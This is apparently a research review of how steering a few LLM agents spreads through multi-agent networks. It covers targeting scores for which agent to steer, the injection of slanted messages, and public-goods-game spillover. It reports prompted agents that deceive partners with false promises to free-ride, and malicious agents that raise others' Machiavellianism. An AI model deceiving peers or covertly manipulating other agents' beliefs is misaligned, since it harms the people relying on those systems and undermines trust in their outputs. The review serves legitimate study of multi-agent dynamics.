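The slope β is the agent's susceptibility on that value. Averaged over values, susceptibility ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. It varied even more between values. For Qwen3-8B, the values the researchers chose as low, medium and high examples had slopes of 0.28, 0.59 and 0.98. Widely shared values such as true friendship tended to have low slopes. Prompting an agent to be more open generally raised its slopes, though by very different amounts.

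This line has the same form as one round of the Friedkin-Johnsen model with no weight on the agent's previous opinion. The anchor weight is 1 − β, and the prior is c/(1 − β). For example, an agent with β = 0.6 and c = 1 has an anchor weight of 0.4 and a prior of 2.5 out of 10. One set of test questions can therefore show both an agent's prior and how strongly the agent holds to it.

Small differences in β compound over several steps. If a change passes through three layers of agents, each reading only the layer before, the fraction that survives is β³, which is 94% for a slope of 0.98, 21% for 0.59 and 2% for 0.28. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in layered networks of Qwen agents, where changes in the high-slope value persisted while those in the low-slope value faded within the first few rounds.

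They also changed one agent at a time in chains, trees, stars and meshes by adding slanted messages to its input. The effect on the system's final output was larger when the changed agent was central and when more of the output agents were downstream of it. The effect was smaller when the changed agent read messages from many others, because it then gave the slanted ones less weight. In Gionis and colleagues' averaging model, a hub's wider reach is likewise offset by its exposure to more agents. Rewriting the hub's own prompt may avoid part of this problem, because the change then doesn't have to compete with the other messages the hub receives.

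### Generalists, specialists and roles

In a population that mixes models, some agents have more influence than others, but apparently not much more. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,560 simulations with 48 agents that judged statements such as whether a given drug treats asthma. Some populations used only a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Others also included 14 specialist versions, fine-tuned on subjects such as medicine, chemistry or computer security. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and their stated professions.

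Giving identical models different professions made them change their views more often, but had no statistically significant effect on consensus. In populations with specialists, the share of agents holding the most common view rose by 17 to 19 percentage points over a run, compared with 3 to 4 points when only the professions differed. Part of this gap arose because the populations with specialists started with less agreement. Matching each specialist's stated profession to its training had no detectable effect on consensus.

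Using specialists also made some agents consistently more influential than others, but an agent's identity explained only 5.75% of the variation in influence when professions were random and 2.95% when they matched. Choosing targets by specialism alone would therefore be unreliable.

The map did not help to predict consensus either. A simple model that used each agent's last belief and the overall mix of beliefs reproduced the level of agreement slightly better than one that used the beliefs of its neighbours. The map did help in El and colleagues' experiments, but they were mainly predicting individual answers, and their links were labelled as friendly or unfriendly. Savcisens and colleagues used random and small-world networks, which lack the highly connected agents in Passaro and colleagues' uneven network. Their results show that position can be unimportant where positions are similar,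 but are little guide to systems with a dominant hub.

### What a targeting score has to combine

This suggests scoring a possible target by its readers as well as its links. Thota and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Constraint-Induced Redistribution of Social Influence in Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically, without language models. In their model, each agent can hold only opinions that fit its own constraints. For example, a drone might disregard any task on the ground. A link's effective strength depends on how well the two agents' constraints align, and linked agents with nothing in common ignore each other when the group is close to neutral. In a star network, the hub stays the most influential agent, but the leaves' influence depends on their alignment with the hub.

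For language models, a simple score for agent i would be

score(i) = dᵢ × (sum over its readers j of βⱼ × wⱼᵢ)

Here dᵢ is how far steering moves what agent i says, and wⱼᵢ is the share of reader j's attention that goes to agent i. The reader's susceptibility, βⱼ, must be measured on the topic in question, because a strong prior lowers it. Priors also affect dᵢ. Steering can't move an agent much if it already leans in the intended direction, and an agent that leans strongly the other way may drift back afterward.

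The example network has 11 agents. H is a hub linked to six others, and L is linked to three. A link between one of H's neighbours and one of L's joins the two groups. Every agent has a prior of 0 and divides its attention equally among its neighbours. The operator can fix either H or L at 1, so d = 1. The table compares the score with a full Friedkin-Johnsen calculation.

| Susceptibility of the readers | Score, H | Score, L | Average of the other ten, H fixed | Average of the other ten, L fixed |
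|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 for H's, 0.9 for L's | 0.55 | 2.25 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

H and L each have a susceptibility of 0.5 in both rows. In the first row, H is about twice as good a target as L, which is what its degree suggests. In the second row, five of H's neighbours read only H, and each moves by 0.1. The sixth also reads one of L's neighbours, so H's score is 5 × 0.1 + 0.1/2 = 0.55. Likewise, L's score is 2 × 0.9 + 0.9/2 = 2.25. Steering L now moves the other agents about four times as far as steering H, although L has half as many links.

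The ranking can change again with the topic. If L's readers hold firm views on the next question and their susceptibility falls to 0.1, L's score drops to 0.25 and H is once more the better choice. An operator who measured susceptibility on one topic and reused it for another could therefore pick the wrong agent.

This is a calculation, and none of the studies above tested it by comparing a hub with stubborn readers to a less connected agent with susceptible ones. The score counts only direct readers, so it underrates agents whose messages others pass on, such as E in the earlier network of eight. It also assumes that readers respond in proportion to what they read, which is false if a behaviour spreads only above a threshold, as sharing did in Baumann and Starnini's measurements. A reader that reacts against its peers would need a negative β.

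An operator can make these measurements without controlling the agents being tested, by sending each agent messages that contradict its answers and seeing how far the answers move. Eon, for example, could test a customer's agent this way if the customer allowed the extra calls.

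## Does a steered minority change the rest, and does the change last?

Susceptibility describes a single exchange, but not where a group ends up after many rounds. The unsteered agents may dilute or offset the steering, or follow it only while it lasts. Most experiments on this use public goods games, in which each agent earns more in the short run by giving less.

### One or two agents that always give

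*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Ten agents played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each started with 10 tokens and decided in every round what share of its wealth to put in the pot. The game tripled the pot and divided it equally, so each token given returned three tokens to the group but only 0.3 to the giver. Depending on the condition, zero, one or two of the ten agents always gave everything they had.

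The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also varied whether agents saw each player's gift or only the average, and whether agents knew when the game would end. They ran each of the 36 combinations three times, for a total of 108 games.

The analysis leaves out the fixed givers, so it measures only spillover to the other agents. In groups without a fixed giver, the share given fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. One fixed giver raised this slope by 2.9 points, nearly halting the decline. Two raised it by 4.3 points, so giving rose by 1.2 points per round. From the first round to the tenth, these slopes amount to a fall of 28 points with no fixed giver and a rise of 11 points with two.

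These slopes apply only to DeepSeek-V3, the regression's reference model. Gemini's slope was 4.4 points higher, so its giving would have risen slightly even without a fixed giver. GPT-4.1's slope was 1.4 points lower than DeepSeek-V3's. Showing every player's gift raised the slope by 3.1 points, about as much as adding one fixed giver.

The fixed givers were scripts, not steered language models. No message could persuade them to give less, so the experiment shows what steered agents might achieve if their steering never weakened. The researchers set the models to give the most repeatable answers possible, so the three runs of each combination may be nearly identical. The 108 games may then provide less evidence than 108 independent games would.

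### How much of the free-riding is arithmetic

Hu and colleagues also concluded that the fixed givers made the other agents more pessimistic and more inclined to free-ride. In every round, each agent predicted what share the others would give on average. The researchers used this prediction to split the agent's own gift into three parts:

own gift = what the others gave + belief error + strategic deviation

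Belief error is the agent's prediction minus what the others gave on average. Strategic deviation is the agent's own gift minus its prediction. Suppose the others give 60% on average, and an agent predicts 50% and gives 45%. Its belief error is −10 points and its strategic deviation is −5 points, which together make up the 15-point gap between its gift and the others' average.

Groups with two fixed givers had belief error 5.0 points lower and strategic deviation 4.1 points lower than groups with none. Hu and colleagues interpret the first change as pessimism and the second as moral hazard, meaning agents with a safety net became less willing to contribute.

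However, the two numbers have to add up to something negative in any group with fixed givers, unless everyone gives everything. Let the unsteered agents give an average share x, and let k of the ten agents always give 1. An unsteered agent's nine companions are then k fixed givers and 9 − k agents like itself, so on average they give

A = [k + (9 − k)x] / 9 = x + k(1 − x)/9

The two parts together equal the agent's own gift minus what the others gave, which averages

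x − A = −k(1 − x)/9

This is zero without fixed givers. The reported changes add up to −0.091, which matches the formula for two fixed givers if x is 0.59. That value of x is a plausible average for groups that began near 55% and rose slowly. Since the total follows from the formula, the only finding is how it divides between the two parts.

The first three rows below are invented, and the last fits the reported changes:

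| Unsteered agents | They give | They predict | The others give | Belief error | Strategic deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed givers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two fixed givers, ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Two fixed givers, noticed but not matched | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two fixed givers, partly noticed, giving rises | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

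The agents in the second and third rows have not changed their giving, but the measure makes those in the second row look pessimistic and those in the third look like free-riders.

Part of the pessimism may also arise because agents' predictions lag behind actual giving. If agents expect the others to repeat the previous round's average, their predictions are 3.1 points too high when giving falls by 3.1 points a round. When the unsteered agents' giving rises by 1.2 points a round, the average of an agent's companions rises by about 0.9, so its predictions are 0.9 points too low. The difference is 4.0 points, so the lag could account for most of the reported 5.0 without any distrust of the fixed givers.

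The unsteered agents gave more when fixed givers were present, so the experiment doesn't show an offsetting response. Free-riding could still have made the increase smaller. To find out, the researchers would have to compare agents that expected the same gifts from others, some in groups with fixed givers and some in groups without.

### After the fixed givers leave

The gain did not carry over to a new game. In an eleventh round, each agent played once with "9 new strangers", none of them a fixed giver. The agents kept only a summary of their own beliefs, with no record of earlier gifts. Those that had played with fixed givers did not give significantly more than those that hadn't. Giving depended much more on the model. Gemini gave generously, DeepSeek gave about 4.1 tokens out of 10, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

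In one exception, GPT-4.1 gave more in the new game after playing with two fixed givers and visible gifts, with an interaction effect of 2.14 tokens. The researchers tested many combinations of conditions, so this result may be due to chance.

The new game also removed any future in which giving could benefit the giver, along with the evidence that others were generous. Even an agent that sincerely matches others' gifts would have given less, so the result doesn't establish Hu and colleagues' interpretation that the agents complied with a norm without adopting it. The researchers also cite word counts from the agents' reasoning, but words about risk fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters, which is too small a change to support their interpretation much.

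The models' weights didn't change during the game, so any effect could last only through the text each agent carried forward. An operator who wants the effect to last should keep the steered agents in place or preserve the record of what they did.

### Minorities steered by prompt

Scripted agents can't show whether a real model holds its new behavior long enough to influence others. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) steered two of five agents by telling them to stay cooperative and resist retaliating. All five ran on the same model, and each pair played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents saw their current partner's moves and anonymous totals from earlier matches. The researchers compared the three agents without this prompt with agents in groups where none had it.

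The spillover was positive for three small reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and negative overall for two small models without this training, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

Another of their tests suggests why. Against scripted partners, the reasoning models cooperated 49 percentage points more often after mutual cooperation than after a partner had exploited them. For the other two models the difference was −7 points. A model that rewards cooperation should be more likely to follow a cooperative partner. The other two models barely distinguished between partners, which might explain an absence of spillover but not the negative spillover they showed. The split may also have causes other than reasoning, since only five models were tested and all were small.

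A lone agent that still responds to its peers may come to behave like them. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) mixed models in a contribution game. Qwen never cooperated when it played only with copies of itself, but it cooperated every time in a group with an elected manager and four models that were more cooperative. A single Qwen agent grouped with four Claude agents also had a 99.5% cooperation rate without a manager. Qwen was selfish by default rather than because of steering, but the same peer influence could return a newly steered agent to its group's habits.

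### What mixed groups do and don't show

Another experiment seems to show that steering works only if every agent receives it. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 70B agents that a bedtime story had shaped their behavior. Eight of the twelve prompts were stories about teamwork. The rest were two nonsense stories, an instruction to maximize one's own reward, and no instruction. Groups of four played five rounds of a public goods game. Each agent had 10 tokens per round, and the pot grew by half.

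Groups of four agents that all had the same teamwork story gave more than groups with the other prompts, and some gave nearly everything. The ranking of the stories was similar in groups of 16 and 32. When the researchers gave each agent a random prompt, collaboration fell and the ranking of earnings reversed. In a later version of the study, Großmann and colleagues report that self-interested agents earned the most in mixed groups, 90.87 tokens on average, while agents with some of the most cooperative stories earned the least. The reversal also appeared when agents divided their tokens among overlapping pots.

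The reversal in earnings also follows from arithmetic. Every agent receives the same share of the pot, so an agent that gives three tokens more than another earns three tokens less. In a mixed group, the agent that gives least therefore always earns most, whether or not the stories affected any other agent. Average giving would fall even if the agents did not influence each other, because a third of the prompts were not about teamwork.

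The earnings even suggest that cooperation survived in mixed groups. If everyone gave everything, each agent would earn 75 tokens over five rounds. A self-interested agent that gave nothing would need the other three to put in a total of S tokens per round, where

10 + (1.5/4) × S = 90.87/5

This gives S ≈ 21.8, or about 7.3 of each agent's 10 tokens. If the self-interested agent gave anything, the others must have given even more.

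The study's test with a scripted free-rider is better evidence of spillover. When one agent in four always gave nothing, the other three gave less, whichever prompt they had. The researchers didn't test a persistently generous agent, or a group that mixed only teamwork stories, so the study can't show whether a generous minority would be diluted.

### When others can leave the work to the steered agent

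An offsetting response is more likely when a task needs only a few agents. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied such a task in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, using four agents running on Gemma 3 12B. In each round, an agent either harvested apples for itself or cleaned up waste for the group. Eight units of waste arrived per round and each cleaner removed four, so two cleaners were enough to keep the orchard healthy. A third added little, which means one agent's cleaning could substitute for another's.

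The researchers used prompts to make agents benevolent, deceptive or neutral. A lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79 apples per round, while the others each earned 3.32. When agents couldn't send messages, the gap was smaller (1.86 versus 2.64). These earnings show that the others profited from the benevolent agent, but not that they cleaned less because of it.

In the opposite case, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 apples per round with messages and 3.76 without. Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. In the groups with one deceptive agent, the unsteered agents cleaned 71 to 78% of the time when the free-rider could mislead them with messages, and 62 to 63% of the time when messages weren't allowed. An operator who checked only whether the orchard stayed clean might miss the free-riding.

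Messages worked better when agents could respond to one partner at a time. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Deceptive agents gained less in this game than in the orchard, because a partner could stop cooperating with them specifically, while no agent in the orchard could keep a free-rider away from the apples. Steering an agent to be generous is therefore safer when other agents can reward generosity and withhold benefits from agents that exploit it.

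### Steering that wears off

A steered agent can influence others only while it keeps its new behavior. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents' traits changed during three-player games. In each of five rounds, the players chatted and then chose whether to cooperate. In some games, all three had a default prompt that called them competitive game players. In others, one had the default prompt, one a benevolent prompt and one a malicious prompt that permitted lying.

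Before and after each game, the default agent answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. The table shows the change in its agreeableness score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The last two columns also come from games with a benevolent and a malicious player, but with a reminder before every turn.

| Model | Three default players | With one benevolent and one malicious player | Default prompt repeated | Default prompt repeated and own traits restated |
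|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For Llama and DeepSeek, competition alone made the default agent less agreeable, and being in the mixed group lowered its agreeableness further. The benevolent player didn't cancel the malicious one's influence. Llama's score for Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others, rose by 0.36 in the mixed games. The other two models' agreeableness changed little.

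Repeating the prompt often made the drift worse. The prompt described the agent as a competitive player and did not mention kindness, so each repetition was another reminder to compete. The researchers did not test whether repeating a benevolent prompt would keep a benevolent agent benevolent, which an operator with a steered agent would need to know.

The more successful reminder added statements that matched traits the model had shown before the game, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." The results probably overstate its benefit, because Chang and colleagues took these statements from the same collection as the test questions. A model's questionnaire answers can also differ from its behavior, as Sun and Zhang found when steering made a model sound more forgiving than it acted. An operator who steers by prompt should still name the desired trait in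 the reminder, then check the agent's choices in later rounds.

Activation steering may fade less, because the operator adds the vector again at every step of the computation. But a lasting change in the agent doesn't necessarily change the group. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, tested this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. They suspected that sycophancy narrowed long conversations between agents to a small range of ideas. With a steering vector, Llama 3 8B's preference for answers that matched the other party's stance fell by 58%.

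The researchers then put the steered agents back into a three-agent conversation for 200 rounds, and the conversation narrowed just as much as before. All three agents were steered, so unsteered agents can't have diluted the effect. Sycophancy probably wasn't the main cause, since ideas also stopped spreading out when a single model talked only to itself. Three runs are too few to rule out a small effect, but they show why an operator should test a vector in the group before choosing which agents to steer with it.

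As a side effect, the vector also made the steered model reluctant to affirm even uncontroversial facts. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that its own vector similarly suppressed agreement with correct statements along with sycophantic agreement. In a team of agents, such a vector could make the steered member reject good answers from its peers.

### How many agents to embed

A mathematical model suggests there is a limit to how much adding more steered agents helps. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) placed programmed agents at random in a network of ordinary players. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b. Ordinary players occasionally copy a neighbour, and are more likely to copy one with a higher payoff. In the basic model, nobody copies the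 programmed agents, so they affect others only through the payoffs they give.

Reciprocating agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Neutral agents give nothing to anyone and receive nothing. If each player has k links, the smallest share of programmed agents that makes cooperation more common than defection among ordinary players in the long run is

reciprocating: ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)

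neutral: ((c/b)k − 1) / ((c/b)(k − 1))

With four links and a cost of half the benefit, the numerator is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. The minimum is 1/3 for reciprocating agents and 1/(0.5 × 3) = 2/3 for neutral ones. Neutral agents help only by taking up places in the network, so cooperators meet fewer defectors.

As the number of programmed agents grows beyond the minimum, cooperation rises to a peak and then falls, because too many programmed agents separate the ordinary cooperators from one another and leave defectors with fewer cooperators to copy. The peaks below follow from Fu and colleagues' formula for networks with four links per player.

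| Cost as a share of the benefit | Reciprocating, minimum | Reciprocating, peak | Neutral, minimum | Neutral, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 5% | 41% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 59% | 67% | 80% |

The first row matches the researchers' main example, in which cooperation peaked when programmed agents made up 40 to 50% of the network. The formula is less accurate above 50%, so the peaks in the second row are rough estimates.

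By the same mathematics, no share of agents that always cooperate makes cooperation prevail. Such an agent gives b to everyone, but a cooperator gives up c when dealing with it and a defector gives up nothing, so the defector gains more. Putting these payoffs into the general formula removes the term that lets programmed agents help. This fits Shirado and Christakis's experiment with people, in which bots that always cooperated did not stop cooperation from declining until they also helped people leave defectors. Hu and colleagues' fixed givers did raise giving, however, perhaps because language models imitate examples as well as responding to payoffs.

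This is a model of payoff imitation with random placement, and its percentages are no guide to how many language models to steer. It also counts cooperation only among ordinary players. An operator who cares about the whole population may gain by steering more agents than the number at which that cooperation peaks, because the additional steered agents contribute too.

### What separates spillover from dilution

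A small calculation combines these influences. Ten agents each give a share of their money, and each unsteered agent responds to the average gift A that it sees from the others. Agents that match others give 0.25 + 0.5A, and agents that offset others give 0.75 − 0.5A. Without steering, either group settles at 0.50. The operator then steers two agents, either by making them give everything permanently or by giving them a stronger inclination to give, 0.5 + 0.5A, that still responds to the others.

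| Unsteered agents | What they see | Steered agents | Steered agents give | Unsteered agents give | Change in the mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Everyone | Fixed | 1.00 | 0.59 | +0.17 |
| Match | Everyone | Still respond | 0.79 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Match | Only the steered agents | Fixed | 1.00 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| Offset | Everyone | Fixed | 1.00 | 0.46 | +0.07 |
| Offset | Only the steered agents | Fixed | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

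Whether the spillover is positive or negative depends on incentives. In the fourth row, the group still gains, but only because the direct effect outweighs the negative spillover.

Agents match or offset others' giving more strongly when they can see it. Showing them only the generous minority raises giving if they tend to match, but reduces it if they tend to offset. This may be why experiments on visibility have had different results. Seeing one another's gifts slowed the decline in giving in Hu and colleagues' games but lowered giving in Ilami and Heydari's, where the agents copied small gifts.

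When the steering doesn't hold, as in the second row, the steered agents slip from 1.00 to 0.79 and the spillover falls by almost half, from 0.09 to 0.05. An operator can limit this loss by renewing the steering or making the steered agents less responsive to their peers, though an agent that ignores its peers may also ignore good advice.

Here, the effect is roughly proportional to the share of agents steered. Matching agents give 0.55 with one fixed giver and 0.59 with two. The effect would not be proportional for a convention with a critical mass.

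The same distinction affects whether a change outlasts the steering. If the operator stops steering the two agents in the first row, the group's gain halves each round and soon disappears, because 0.50 is the only level at which matching agents settle. A naming convention can survive the removal of the committed agents who established it, because each remaining agent still does best by using the name the others use. To find out which case applies, an operator can run several copies of the system, switch the steering off halfway through some of them, and compare the unsteered agents' behavior over the remaining rounds.
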